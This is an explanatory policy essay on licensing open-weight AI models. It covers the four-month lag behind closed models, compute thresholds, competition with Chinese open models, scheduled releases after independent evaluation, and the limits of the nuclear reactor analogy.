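In May 2026 Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The gap on Epoch's capability index was 8 points, about the same as the gap between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

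Other estimates of the gap differ. *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*, in The National Law Review, reports that federal testers put two Chinese open models about six and eight months behind. The UK AI Security Institute estimated a gap of four to seven months for hacking and related tasks, down from six to ten in 2025, but Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that the overall gap had widened slightly since October 2025.

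A lag of this size is a problem for any rule that covers only the leading models. Suppose a closed model that can find flaws in hospital software comes out on 1 January, after a government review. By 1 May an open model can do the same. The leading closed models have improved by then, so the open model is not among the leading models and needs no review. It is as dangerous as the closed model was in January, except to hospitals that have repaired their software since.

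A rule tied to a specific ability, such as breaking into a well-defended network, would still cover the open model in May. It would also cover more developers every year as models with that ability became cheaper to build, including some of the small developers that a high threshold is meant to exempt.

A compute threshold has a different weakness, in that it can miss leading models. Epoch AI estimates that several leading open models, the latest being Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 in January 2026, each took between 4 × 10²⁴ and 6 × 10²⁴ operations to train. That is roughly a twentieth of the FRONTIER Act's threshold of 10²⁶, so the Act would not have covered those models even if American companies had made them. Epoch AI's rough estimate for GPT-5, a closed model, is also below the threshold.

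The lag also limits how long a review of closed models can take. A 30-day review would use up a quarter of a four-month lead. If the review took 18 months, as it may for a reactor, open models could have the same abilities 14 months before the closed model came out. That gap would probably be smaller, because some open developers train their models on the answers of closed ones (called distillation) and would have less to copy if American companies released their models later.

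### Would open development move to China?

Chinese open-weight models already made up 41 per cent of downloads on Hugging Face between February 2025 and February 2026, compared with 36.5 per cent for American ones, according to figures that the Manhattan Institute cites. America had no licensing requirement for open models during that year. The Institute attributes the Chinese lead to American companies releasing open models too irregularly for developers to plan around them. Dawn's *US crackdown on top AI fuels open-source surge* reports that Meta, once the best-known American supporter of open models, has also stepped back from them.

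People who expect a licence to help China often point to the summer of 2026. The US government restricted Anthropic's models on 12 June. According to Lawfare, the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 the next day and advertised that anyone could download it across borders. The timing was good for marketing, but Z.ai must have trained the model well before the order. Dawn reports that the combined share of Google, Anthropic and OpenAI on OpenRouter fell from 55 to 33 per cent between January and June. The order came late in that period, so most of the fall probably had other causes, such as price. But the customers Dawn interviewed said the sudden loss of Fable had made them take open models more seriously.

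A licence required only for models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations would have little direct effect on American open development, if its models stay as small as they have been. Training OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b took about 4.9 × 10²⁴ operations. Requiring a licence for every open model would be much more damaging. An American start-up could either wait for permission to publish its own model or build on the Chinese model Qwen immediately. An article in Just Security warns that shutting down open development in the United States would steer the spread of open AI towards Chinese models.

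That could make users less safe. In a 2025 test by federal evaluators, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests when testers used common tricks to get round its safeguards, compared with 8 per cent for American models. Open weights don't fully explain the difference, because OpenAI's gpt-oss, which also has open weights, was at least as hard to hijack as any of the DeepSeek models.

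China may eventually stop publishing its best models. Ethan Mollick, a professor at the University of Pennsylvania, told Dawn that if models as capable as Mythos are risky, China will not want them to be open either. Amodei also thinks that testing would have to be global to work, and hopes that China would cooperate against biological weapons because they endanger China too. Until then, he would limit what Chinese developers can train by stopping the sale and smuggling of advanced chips. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) says in its subtitle that controls can still work, "but only at the right chokepoints".

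### Scheduled releases after an independent evaluation

The leading American laboratories want Congress to protect them from antitrust law when they cooperate on security, for example by sharing information about attempts to steal or distil their models. The Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, proposes that in return for this protection, a laboratory should have to publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, once each has passed an independent risk evaluation.

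This keeps the check before release but, unlike an ordinary licence, gives companies a reason to publish. It applies only to laboratories that choose the protection, so a start-up that did not want it could publish its models as before.

Timing is the difficult part. Suppose a laboratory has to publish each model's weights a year after it starts selling access. If Chinese open models are four months behind the frontier, they will have matched the American model eight months before its weights appear. To stay competitive, the laboratory would have to publish within about four months, or within six to eight if the federal testers' estimates are more accurate. The dangers the evaluators were looking for might still be serious then, and the laboratory would be giving away a model that was still earning money. The Institute accepts that an open model must be strong enough to compete, safe enough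 to publish and of little use to companies that want to copy frontier models. It believes such models exist, but only in a narrow range.

Under the antitrust protection, laboratories allowed to discuss security with each other might also discuss prices or release dates, and Max von Thun has already warned of a "safety cartel". The protection would have to cover only specific topics, and someone would have to check that the companies kept to them.

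### Why a reactor is a poor guide to open weights

The NRC regulates reactors, which stay where companies build them and can't be copied the way a computer file can. Inspectors can visit a plant such as Vogtle, and the Commission can order its owners to shut it down.

A model's weights are both the design and the finished product. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. At one byte each, they would fill 2.8 terabytes, which someone with a one-gigabit connection could download in a little over six hours. A thief with a complete set of drawings for NuScale's reactor would still need billions of dollars, a site, fuel and years of construction, while someone who downloads Kimi K3 needs only enough chips to run it, and can rent them.

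The NRC's certified reactor designs are the closest equivalent in nuclear power to open-weight models, but each company that uses such a design still needs a licence for its own plant. Regulators may examine an open-weight model only once, before its release, and they have to allow for every user and every later change to the model.

Licensing open-weight models also raises a free speech question that the NRC has never had to consider in licensing reactors. Publishing weights resembles publishing a document, and American courts are suspicious of rules that require permission to publish. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights count as speech, but thinks that any licensing system for them should include First Amendment protections.
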